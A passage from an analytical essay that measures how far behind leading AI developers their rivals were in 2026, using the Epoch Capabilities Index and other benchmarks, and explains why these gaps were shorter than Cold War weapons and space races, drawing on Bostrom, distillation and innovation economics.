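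But some followers had probably started before September. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek's researchers published the formula for comparing a group of attempts, which they had already used to train a smaller model in mathematics. It is unclear from these dates when they began work on R1 itself. The main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days of computing in total, so a team with the base model and the formula could have started after the announcement and still had a preview ready in 69 days, but it could equally have been most of the way there when o1-preview was announced.

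A follower that already has nearly everything it needs can respond quickly to a demonstration, as the US Army did after Sputnik. The o1 case doesn't show how long a company without a strong base model would have taken, and the chips and data to build one would have cost far more than the reasoning training did.

It also gives little information about leads that a company keeps private. Nobody outside OpenAI could measure how good its unreleased models were in January 2025, and the other developers have not said when they got their first results. Google might have been a few weeks or a year behind OpenAI in 2023.

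The Information reported in August 2024 that OpenAI was using a larger version of Strawberry to write training data for its next big model, Orion (quoted in the LessWrong post *Did they name it after the strawberry problem!?*). If that is right, OpenAI was benefiting from its reasoning model before the four-month lag began.

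## Measured gaps between AI developers in 2026

R1's lag behind o1-preview was fairly easy to measure because OpenAI had introduced a new kind of model. Most releases in 2026 improved on existing models, so they gave no clear starting point for measuring a lag. Comparing developers now usually means converting differences in test scores into months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most useful scale for this because it covers most leading models since 2023.

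### From test scores to months

A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty, more than 50 by June 2026. It treats each model as having one level of general capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and a slope that describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows a logistic curve:

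expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 50%, one at 155 should score 73%, and one at 175 should score 99%. Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI.

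Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

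One measure of a follower's lag is the number of months between its model's release and the release of the first model that scored at least as high. Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 151.6. The first model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind.

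That figure is rough. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the model's true score were 148.4, it would have been more than eight months behind, since GPT-5 passed that score in August 2025. If it were 159.3, Kimi K2.6 would have been the highest-scoring model in the world for three days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. This comparison probably exaggerates the uncertainty because it changes only one model's score, but a lag for a single model could easily be wrong by a month or two.

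The number of months that each point represents also changes. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A follower that stayed the same number of points behind would have nearly halved its lag in months.

### Who held the record

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days. No later model has led for nearly as long, and the median lead among the 17 record holders between GPT-4 and June 2026 lasted about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI.

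The table lists the record holders since November 2025. The last column shows how many days passed before a different company released a model that was about as good.

| Record holder | Took the record | ECI (confidence interval) | Days at the top | Days until another company matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 (150.9 to 160.4) | 23 | 23 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 (152.2 to 161.4) | 56 | 56 |
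| OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 (153.8 to 164.1) | 28 | 70 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 (155.4 to 165.5) | 49 | 84 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 (158.4 to 170.3) | Until the summer | 47 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | 162 | Until 2 September | Until 2 September |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 September 2026 | 164 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
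| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 166, later 169 | 67 | 67 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | Roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November | 8 or fewer |

The first five scores come from Epoch AI's June 2026 update. The next three come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Fable 5.2's score and raised GPT-6 Astra's from 166 to 169. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds benchmarks and models, so subtracting a June score from a November one would be misleading.

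OpenAI held the record for nearly nine months, from December to September, but only by repeatedly releasing slightly better models. The last column shows that it was never more than 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. The median of the eight numeric lags is about seven weeks, the same as Epoch AI's figure for how long a single model leads. The shortest lag was Fable 5.1's. Anthropic released it on 2 September, and OpenAI responded with GPT-6 Astra so quickly that *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) covered both launches early on 4 September, Beijing time.

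These are small differences on an imprecise scale. The confidence intervals of the first five record holders all include the range from 158.4 to 160.4, so the data alone are consistent with all five being equally capable. Five consecutive increases are unlikely to be pure noise, and each new OpenAI model was probably better than the last. But Epoch AI warns that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

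Recalculating the scores can also change who led. In June, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, Anthropic's first lead on the index in more than a year. A later update put GPT-5.5 Pro back ahead by 0.3 points, which the table counts as a match after 47 days. Requiring a strictly higher score would lengthen that gap, possibly to 132 days, when Fable 5.1 came out. GPT-5.3 Codex's 70-day lead would fall to 14 days under the scores Epoch AI published in the spring, which put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly ahead of it. In a version from around the start of the year, Gemini 3 Pro was still two points ahead of GPT-5.2.

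The leader also depends on the subject. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models on a different set of tests, scored both models at 53 on its own index, though GPT-6 Astra cost about 40% as much per task.

Rankings also differed for the next pair of models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists them as the top two on the ECI. Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first on their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, law and biology, but thought it was bad at software engineering. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be so close that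 which one is ahead depends on the test.

### Companies further back

Google and other well-funded American companies trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. Google last held the record in December 2025. At the end of May 2026, its best score was still Gemini 3.1 Pro's 155.1, which others had passed almost four months earlier. The other well-funded American companies were further behind than Google, and one of them trailed the best Chinese models.

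The table applies the same method as for Kimi K2.6 to five other followers, with scores from Epoch AI's June update.

| Model | Released | Weights | ECI | Already passed by | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Nearly 4 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April 2026 | Closed | 148.9 | GPT-5 | More than 8 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | Open | 149.7 | GPT-5 | More than 8 |
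| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | Closed | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Open | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | Nearly 7 |

xAI's lag is surprising, since nine months earlier its Grok 4 had been the first competing model to beat OpenAI's o3. A company can evidently drop from nearly level to more than eight months behind in less than a year. Nationality and money are therefore poor guides to a company's position. Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all had better models than xAI that spring.

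### Open-weight models

The lag of open-weight models shows how long the leading companies can keep a capability to themselves. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured this lag at three months on average, or about 7 points. By the end of May 2026 it was four months and 8 points, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as "widening slightly".

A change of one month and one point is too small to establish a trend, given the uncertainty about each score. Both averages may also be too low. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make these models look better than they are.

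A four-month lag also looks short for a gap of 8 points. The best score on the index rose 20 points in the 13 and a half months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or about 1.5 points a month. At that pace, 8 points would take more than five months. Epoch AI compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The open-weight models Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were five to nine months behind at release. A method that counts near misses as matches would give shorter lags, which could explain some of the difference. Four to seven months seems a safer estimate of how far behind open-weight models were in the first half of 2026.

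### Chinese models

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap stayed between 4 and 14 months. Every record holder in that period was American.

The Chinese gap overlaps with the open-weight gap because the best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese. China's best model is at least as good as its best open-weight model, so the Chinese lag in early 2026 was probably no longer than the open-weight lag. That limit would be four months on Epoch AI's own figures, clearly shorter than the average of seven. On the stricter method used in the table, it would be about six months, only slightly shorter than the average.

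Other measurements suggest that China was catching up quickly. Bloomberg Intelligence put its performance gap with the US at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is state-run, but its figure continues the trend in Bloomberg Intelligence's data.

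The ECI shows no such trend. DeepSeek's V3.2 was 8.1 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and Qwen3.7-Max was 8.1 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence fell by about half.

Both could be right, because a gap in percentages shrinks as scores approach 100%. On the imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a leader at 160 would score 88% and a follower at 152 would score 60%. If both then improved by 15 points, to 175 and 167, they would score 99% and 97%. The gap in scores would shrink from 28 percentage points to less than 3, though the follower would still be 8 points behind on the underlying scale. Percentage scores are therefore a bad way to measure a lag unless the test is still hard for both developers.

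Chinese models beat recent American ones on some tests. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 62% on a benchmark of business workflows, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 60% but behind Grok 4.6 at 67% and GPT-6 Astra at 69%. GPT-5.6 Sol had held the ECI record only days before. But one benchmark is weak evidence of general capability, and Fable 5.2's jump to 174 in November raised the level Chinese companies have to reach. On this evidence, the Chinese gap was not clearly widening or closing in 2026.

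### Twenty-five points on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, rates AI models by users' votes, so nobody has to write an exam or decide which questions matter. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that the best models from four companies were within 25 Arena points of one another in March 2026.

Arena points work like the chess ratings that Kokotajlo borrowed to compare armies. If one model is d points ahead, its expected share of the votes, leaving out ties, is

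win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a 25-point lead this gives 53.6%, so visitors would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's in about 54 of 100 comparisons. Most individual users could not tell from a few questions which model was better.

The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were similarly close on the ECI that month, within three points of one another.

But a small gap on Arena doesn't prove that two models are nearly equal. By this formula, the open model that nearly tied with ChatGPT in the "no moat" memo was only 12 points behind, though models of that kind had mostly copied ChatGPT's style. Votes on everyday questions may also not reflect the differences that matter most for a decisive advantage, such as the ability to do AI research or break into computer networks. If nearly all models can answer a question well, even a much more capable model will win only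 about half the votes.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. DeepMind had said nothing about Gopher for a year, whereas the public knew that Mythos Preview existed and roughly what it could do, though most people could not use or test it.

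Restricted releases leave the public record incomplete. Epoch AI's data include an entry for an early version of Mythos Preview, but no ECI score for it. At the time, GPT-5.4 Pro held the record with 157.9. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and it scored 161.0. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic took the lead in early April, two weeks before GPT-5.5 Pro appeared, and the table of record holders omits Mythos Preview. The public would also have got a model of this level about two months after Anthropic first gave one to its partners.

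Government testers had better access. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without help. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. The institute's 1 December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, says both OpenAI models took over a much harder network in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders opposed them, and a setup error had given them some extra access at the start.

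OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it had clearly matched Mythos Preview at breaking into networks within five months. Five months is an upper limit on the lag, because taking over a hardened network requires much more skill than taking over the weakly defended one, and an earlier OpenAI model may have matched Mythos Preview months before Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the hardened network, which suggests that most of the improvement came between the summer and September.

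Anthropic has continued to split its releases. In November, it launched Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans. Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that the company reserved a twin called Mythos 5.2, without the same safeguards, for vetted groups. Fable 5.2's ECI may be a fair measure of general ability, but it is a much weaker measure of what the vetted groups can do with Mythos 5.2 in fields where safeguards restrict Fable 5.2.

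### What companies have not released

Some models never reach even a small group of outsiders. Epoch AI's June data include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, again without a score. The clearest example came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to Retraction Watch, they contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

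GPT-6 Astra led the ECI that day, and two months later the public still could not tell how far ahead of it the unreleased model was. Existing benchmarks might not have helped much, because OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. A perfect score would have been only 2.4 percentage points higher. The manuscripts showed that OpenAI had a large lead over published work in mathematics, but not whether Anthropic or Google had something similar in private.

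In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of this acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

When progress is faster, a private lead of the same duration is a larger gap in capability. Suppose a company finishes its models two months before the public can use them, as with Mythos Preview and Fable 5. At 1.5 ECI points a month, roughly the pace of the index during METR's earlier period, its private model would be 3 points ahead of its public one. At twice that pace, it would be 6 points ahead, slightly more than Fable 5.2's margin over GPT-6 Astra. These numbers are only illustrative because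 METR did not measure progress on the ECI, but they show how a private lead could exceed any lead in the public rankings without lasting longer.

This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. If OpenAI has sped up as much, the lag between them in months could stay the same while the difference in capability grows, like Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway ramp. OpenAI released a model roughly as good as Fable 5.2 within about a week, so its public models seem to have kept up. METR's assessment can't settle the question because it covered only Anthropic. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers speed up.

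## Why the AI gaps were shorter than the Cold War ones

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. In 2026, a rival company usually had an AI model about as good as the best one within seven weeks. Part of the difference between these figures comes from measuring them in different ways.

### The Cold War lags, recounted

Bostrom's median of 20 months depends on a few choices of milestone. The table recalculates it under other definitions that historians could reasonably defend.

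| What counts | Six lags, shortest to longest (months) | Median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's milestones | 1, 4, 4, 36, 49, 60 | 20 |
| The Soviet device of 1953 as a fusion bomb | 1, 4, 4, 9, 49, 60 | 6.5 |
| The first fusion bomb an aircraft could carry, which puts the Soviet Union ahead | 1, 4, 4, 6, 49, 60 | 5 |
| A person in orbit and a full-range ICBM flight | 4, 10, 15, 36, 49, 60 | 25.5 |
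| A person in orbit, a full-range ICBM flight and the 1953 device | 4, 9, 10, 15, 49, 60 | 12.5 |

Bostrom's list has no lags between 4 and 36 months, so redefining a single race can shift the median by more than a year. The lags for the fission bomb and MIRV are at least four years on every line.

Rivals took 7 to 14 months to match GPT-3, 8 to 11 to match GPT-4 and 2 to 4 to match o1-preview. All of these lags are shorter than Bostrom's median, but most are longer than his three rocket lags. If the 1953 device counts, GPT-4's lead was longer than the median Cold War lag. So AI leads have not generally been shorter than Cold War leads. The open questions are why no AI company has had a lead of four or five years and why leads have kept shrinking since GPT-4.

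### Thresholds and rising scores

The atomic bomb gap runs from one country's first test to its rival's first test, and each happens only once. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a new gap starts each time a model beats the record by a point and ends when another company matches that score.

Suppose two companies are level and both improve by 1.5 points a month. Each releases a model every four months, and they take turns, so a new model appears every two months and scores 3 points more than the last. Each company then holds the record for two months, and the measured lag is two months, although neither company is ahead. If both released models twice as often, the measured lag would fall to one month with no change in the technology. Some of the seven-week leads of 2026 probably arose this way.

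A rising scale doesn't always make lags look short. The Soviet Union had a fusion bomb 9 or 36 months after Mike but did not match Mike's explosive power until October 1961, almost nine years after Mike. Measured by explosive power, the second nuclear race would have looked like one of the most lopsided of the century.

The closest AI equivalent of a Cold War lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability level and the follower's first model to reach it. On that measure, the leading open-weight models of spring 2026 were five to nine months behind. OpenAI took at most five months to match Mythos Preview at breaking into computer networks. The lag in general capability between OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have been weeks or less, so the AI lags were still shorter than those for nuclear bombs after correcting for how they were measured.

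### What more rivals can explain

The United States and the Soviet Union were the only serious contenders in each of Bostrom's races, while at least five companies had reasoning models within six months of o1-preview. With more competitors, the gap between first and second is likely to be smaller. Bostrom considered this in an endnote, assuming that the projects' timing followed a normal distribution. He gave no figures, but some are easy to calculate.

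Let F(t) be the chance that any one project has finished by time t, and let there be n projects with independent finishing times. The leader is alone at time t if exactly one project has finished, which has probability n × F(t) × (1 − F(t))^(n−1). Adding up this probability over all times gives the average length of the lead:

expected lead = ∫ n F(t) (1 − F(t))^(n−1) dt

For two projects whose finish dates have a standard deviation of σ, the expected gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 12 months, so about two-thirds of projects finish within a year of the average date.

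| Number of projects | Expected lead (months) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 4.3 |

Increasing the number of rivals from two to ten cuts the lead by about half, but adding another ninety makes surprisingly little difference. Bostrom also noticed this slow decline, and he thought any one technology would rarely have more than a handful of serious competitors. He wrote that many people design T-shirts but only a few firms develop the next generation of graphics cards.

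The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much closer the finishing times must also have been. Bostrom's six lags average 26 months, which with two rivals implies a standard deviation of about 23 months. Five rivals with the same standard deviation would have an average lead of 15 months. GPT-4's lead of 8 to 11 months fits five rivals with a standard deviation of 12 to 16 months, so a larger field and moderately closer finishing times could explain it. A lead of seven weeks would need a standard deviation of only about two and a half months. Frequent releases exaggerate the fall in lead times, but the leading companies must also have finished much closer together than the superpowers did.

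The assumption of independence is wrong, since followers watch the leader and copy it. Extra rivals also limit the leader's advantage when one follower falters, an effect that an average doesn't show. If Stalin had delayed the Soviet bomb, the American monopoly would have lasted until the British test of 1952. When Google and xAI fell behind in 2026, Anthropic still matched OpenAI.

### What the followers already had

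The next table compares the AI cases with the older ones. Lags are in months unless stated otherwise, and the third column is the number of projects with a realistic chance of coming first or second.

| Case | Lag | Serious projects | Scarce inputs | Secrecy | What the follower could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 | 2 | Uranium, reactors | Strict, but spies got through | Stolen designs, then Hiroshima |
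| Fusion bomb | 9 or 36 | 2 | A workable design | Strict | An outdated plan, American tests |
| Satellite | 4 | 2 | Large rockets | Plans public, rockets secret | The satellite in orbit |
| Person in space | 1 or 10 | 2 | Powerful, reliable rockets | Partial | The flight |
| ICBM | 4 or 15 | 2 | Rockets, launch sites | Strict | Test flights |
| MIRV | 60 | 2 | Small computers, accurate guidance | Strict | Test flights |
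| Public-key cryptography | About 28 to 64 | 2, working separately | Mathematical insight | Complete | Nothing |
| Reusable booster | 118 | Several | A new rocket, money | Low | Landings shown live |
| GPT-3 | 7 to 14 | About 5 | Chips, engineers | Method published, weights private | A detailed paper, a product |
| GPT-4 | 8 to 11 | About 5 | Chips, engineers | Method secret | A product |
| Reasoning models | 2 to 4 | At least 5 | A strong base model, chips | Method mostly secret | A product, an outline of the method |
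| Record holders since late 2025 | Median 7 weeks | 2 or 3 | Chips, engineers | Method secret | Mostly public products |

Espionage is a poor explanation for the short AI leads because it applies equally well to the long Cold War lags. The Soviet Union had the design of the American plutonium bomb and still lagged by four years. In the AI race, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Stolen files may be more useful to a company with the computers to use them than stolen blueprints were to a country without uranium, but then access to computers would be much of the explanation.

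Seeing what the leader had done is also not enough to explain the short gaps. SpaceX's rivals watched its boosters land for almost ten years before one of them landed its own. The number of rivals is a poor guide to the length of a lag too, because the space race had only two countries and still produced lags of one and four months.

In the races with short lags, the follower also had nearly everything it needed when the leader succeeded. The US Army had rockets in storage when Sputnik went up, and DeepSeek had a strong base model and a training formula soon after o1-preview came out. In the slow races, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and improve its electronics, and SpaceX's rivals had to design new rockets. Public-key cryptography is the exception because it needed no equipment, but the academics still took over five years to reach the main idea because nobody had told them there was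 anything to find.

A quick follower therefore seems to need both the inputs and a reason to believe the effort will be worthwhile. Several AI companies have had both since ChatGPT made language models famous in late 2022, whereas the Cold War superpowers rarely had both at once.

### Chips for sale

General Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium so that nobody else could make a bomb. No AI company has been able to do anything like that with chips. Nvidia sells to many of the leading American developers, and a start-up that cannot afford a data centre can rent computing time in someone else's. A follower also pays less if it waits. Cottier's figures for GPT-3 imply that the cost of the final training run fell to about a seventh in two years, as chips and free software improved.

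The Soviet Union could not order a reactor from the company that had built the American one. Even with a stolen design, it took about as long as the United States to get from its first reactor to its first bomb. AI developers can buy from a supplier that does the equivalent work for all its customers.

This also helps explain why the companies finish so close together. A new generation of chips reaches the large buyers at roughly the same time, so their next models improve together. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo compared such shared progress to a wind that pushes every car equally and so shortens the time between them. The rocket and bomb programmes shared very little progress of this kind. Each superpower built its own plants, though both had started with German rocketry and published nuclear physics.

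### Papers and people

Publication helped followers in the GPT-3 era. AI21 Labs took its training settings from OpenAI's paper, and other researchers released free software for splitting a large model across many chips. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations in the United States, found that scientific ideas most often took 3.3 years to pass between firms, compared with 4.8 years for technology. Publishing seems to help ideas spread faster, but even 3.3 years is several times longer than GPT-4's lead. Citation lags also include the time spent writing and publishing a paper, so they overstate how long engineers wait to try an idea.

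Leads kept shrinking after OpenAI stopped disclosing its methods, so publication can't explain the continued decline. OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, yet its lead with that model was shorter than some estimates of its lead with GPT-3. It disclosed only an outline of how it had trained o1, and rivals matched o1-preview even faster.

Employees know much of what companies leave out of their papers. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988), a study of how firms get new ideas, reports that engineers who lack some piece of know-how usually cannot find it in print. Working it out alone is slow and expensive, so they have good reason to ask colleagues elsewhere, and the people most likely to know often work at competing firms.

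AI researchers can also take what they know to a new employer. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind shortly before work on Gopher began, and Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI. These are anecdotes, and they don't show how many months the moves saved. But American weapons designers could not freely leave Los Alamos for a job in Moscow, so far less knowledge spread this way during the Cold War.

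The British case suggests that the movement of people between employers explains only part of why the AI gaps were shorter. Britain's scientists returned from Los Alamos knowing a great deal about the bomb, but the country still needed nearly six years to build one because it had no plants to make plutonium. Experienced people save the most time when their new employer already has the equipment.

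### Products that answer questions

A company that sells access to an AI model also lets its competitors use it. They can query it as many times as they like to learn what it does well, then test their own model on the same questions to see where they are behind. Soviet physicists could study the fallout from an American bomb, but they could not run tests on the bomb itself.

A competitor can also save a stronger model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. This can save a lot of trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may make 16 attempts at a hard problem and get one right, while a model that copies a stronger model's solution starts with a correct example. The stronger model's reasoning is especially valuable to copy. Sunny Cheung, an analyst quoted in TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense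 systems*, said that getting the right output was comparatively easy and that teaching a model the reasoning behind it was "much harder". This gave OpenAI a reason to hide o1's full chains of thought.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reported that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said the campaigns went back to late 2024 and listed which American models each company had used.

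Some of the evidence had come from Anthropic, which said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is a lot of material for the later stages of training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of solved problems and other tasks, a twentieth as many, to make the finished R1. But 16 million exchanges would be very little for training a base model. If each ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text used to train R1's base model.

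A distiller needs a capable model of its own to train, and building one takes a great many chips. TechRadar's article is therefore only partly right to argue that, because someone else has already done the most demanding work, distillation does not need the advanced chips that American export controls keep from China.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and American officials accused it of distilling American models and threatened sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July, before the advisory came out, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. This is plausible because distillation is common throughout the industry, but it would affect the gap less, since a leader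 usually has less to learn from a weaker model than a follower has from a stronger one.

Epoch AI's measurements don't clearly show that distillation shortened the Chinese lag. They put the lag between 4 and 14 months throughout 2023 to 2025, and the gap in index points was the same in June 2026 as in December 2025. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described a much larger change, from up to five years behind to just a few months. If the distillation campaigns began in late 2024 and shortened the lag substantially, one would expect a clearer fall after that date. Perhaps China would have fallen further behind without them, but the index can't show this.

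The acting director of CISA said that the distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap", AFCEA reported. Distillation alone is unlikely to close it completely, because a follower can copy a model only after gaining access to it, and then needs time to collect answers, train and test. Distillation is also a poor explanation for the closest race, between OpenAI and Anthropic. They have traded the lead within days, which is too fast for one to have built its competing model from the other's answers.

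### Commercial races as precedents

Bostrom looked at weapons and rockets because he was interested in power relations between states. The companies that came to lead AI sold products, and by 2014 economists had studied how quickly firms catch up with each other.

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned their secrets. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. They would need more time to build their own version. Still, a forecaster using Mansfield's findings would have expected OpenAI's advantage in knowledge to last about a year, close to the time rivals took to match GPT-3 and GPT-4.

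*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long the first seller of a new product had the market to itself. For 46 major innovations, the average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for those introduced between 1967 and 1986. The later average is 41 months, twice Bostrom's median, so commercial precedents would not necessarily have given a shorter forecast.

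The interval fell from 33 years to 3.4 over about three-quarters of a century, halving roughly every 23 years. At that rate, it would have been about 13 months by 2014 and 10 to 11 months by 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in 2022 and released in 2023, had a lead of 8 to 11 months. The match is partly luck, because the calculation uses only two data points and Agarwal and Gort counted the arrival of any competitor, including those with worse products. But somebody could have made this extrapolation in 2014, and it would have predicted GPT-4's lead better than the median of Box 5.

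Bostrom cited one commercial study but did not use it in his estimate. Josh Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) looked at makers of computer disk drives and found that firms behind the leader innovated more. This agreed with Jennifer Reinganum's theory that a leader gains less than a follower from inventing a better product, because some of the new sales replace sales the leader already has. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether AI companies would behave the same way.

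Between November 2025 and November 2026, a new model broke the ECI record eight times. A trailing company took the record four times, and OpenAI broke its own record the other four. One possible reason trailing companies didn't take it more often is the number of competitors, since Lerner found a weaker effect where there were many entrants. Another is that an AI company that stops improving its models while they sell well may lose those sales within weeks.

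### Weapons that became harder to copy

These studies all suggest that copying is fairly quick and has been getting quicker. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying advanced weapons has instead become slower. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 by the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with the others, so the difficulty grows much faster than the number of parts.

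The first case is the Dreadnought, the British battleship that made all existing battleships obsolete in 1906. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and its navy had ignored reports of the new design, but within three to five years it built ships that were equivalent and in some respects better. The second case is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China had far more money and foreign technology than Germany had had, and it spied on a huge scale, but its fighter was still inferior to the F-22 twenty years after the Chinese programme began.

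Gilli and Gilli gave two reasons why advanced weapons are hard to copy. The first is that an imitator now needs very specialised factories and laboratories before it can use a stolen design. The Soviet Union once obtained information on how to make quiet American submarine propellers, but its machines were not accurate enough to cut them. The second is that much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and one defector could explain only a small part of it. The US Navy itself spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and the experts had left.

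Mauro Gilli told an interviewer that the most common objection came from political scientists who believed a determined government would find a way to imitate (Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*). He answered that China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent over $20 billion on them in the previous decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. He thought imitation was still possible but much harder than it used to be.

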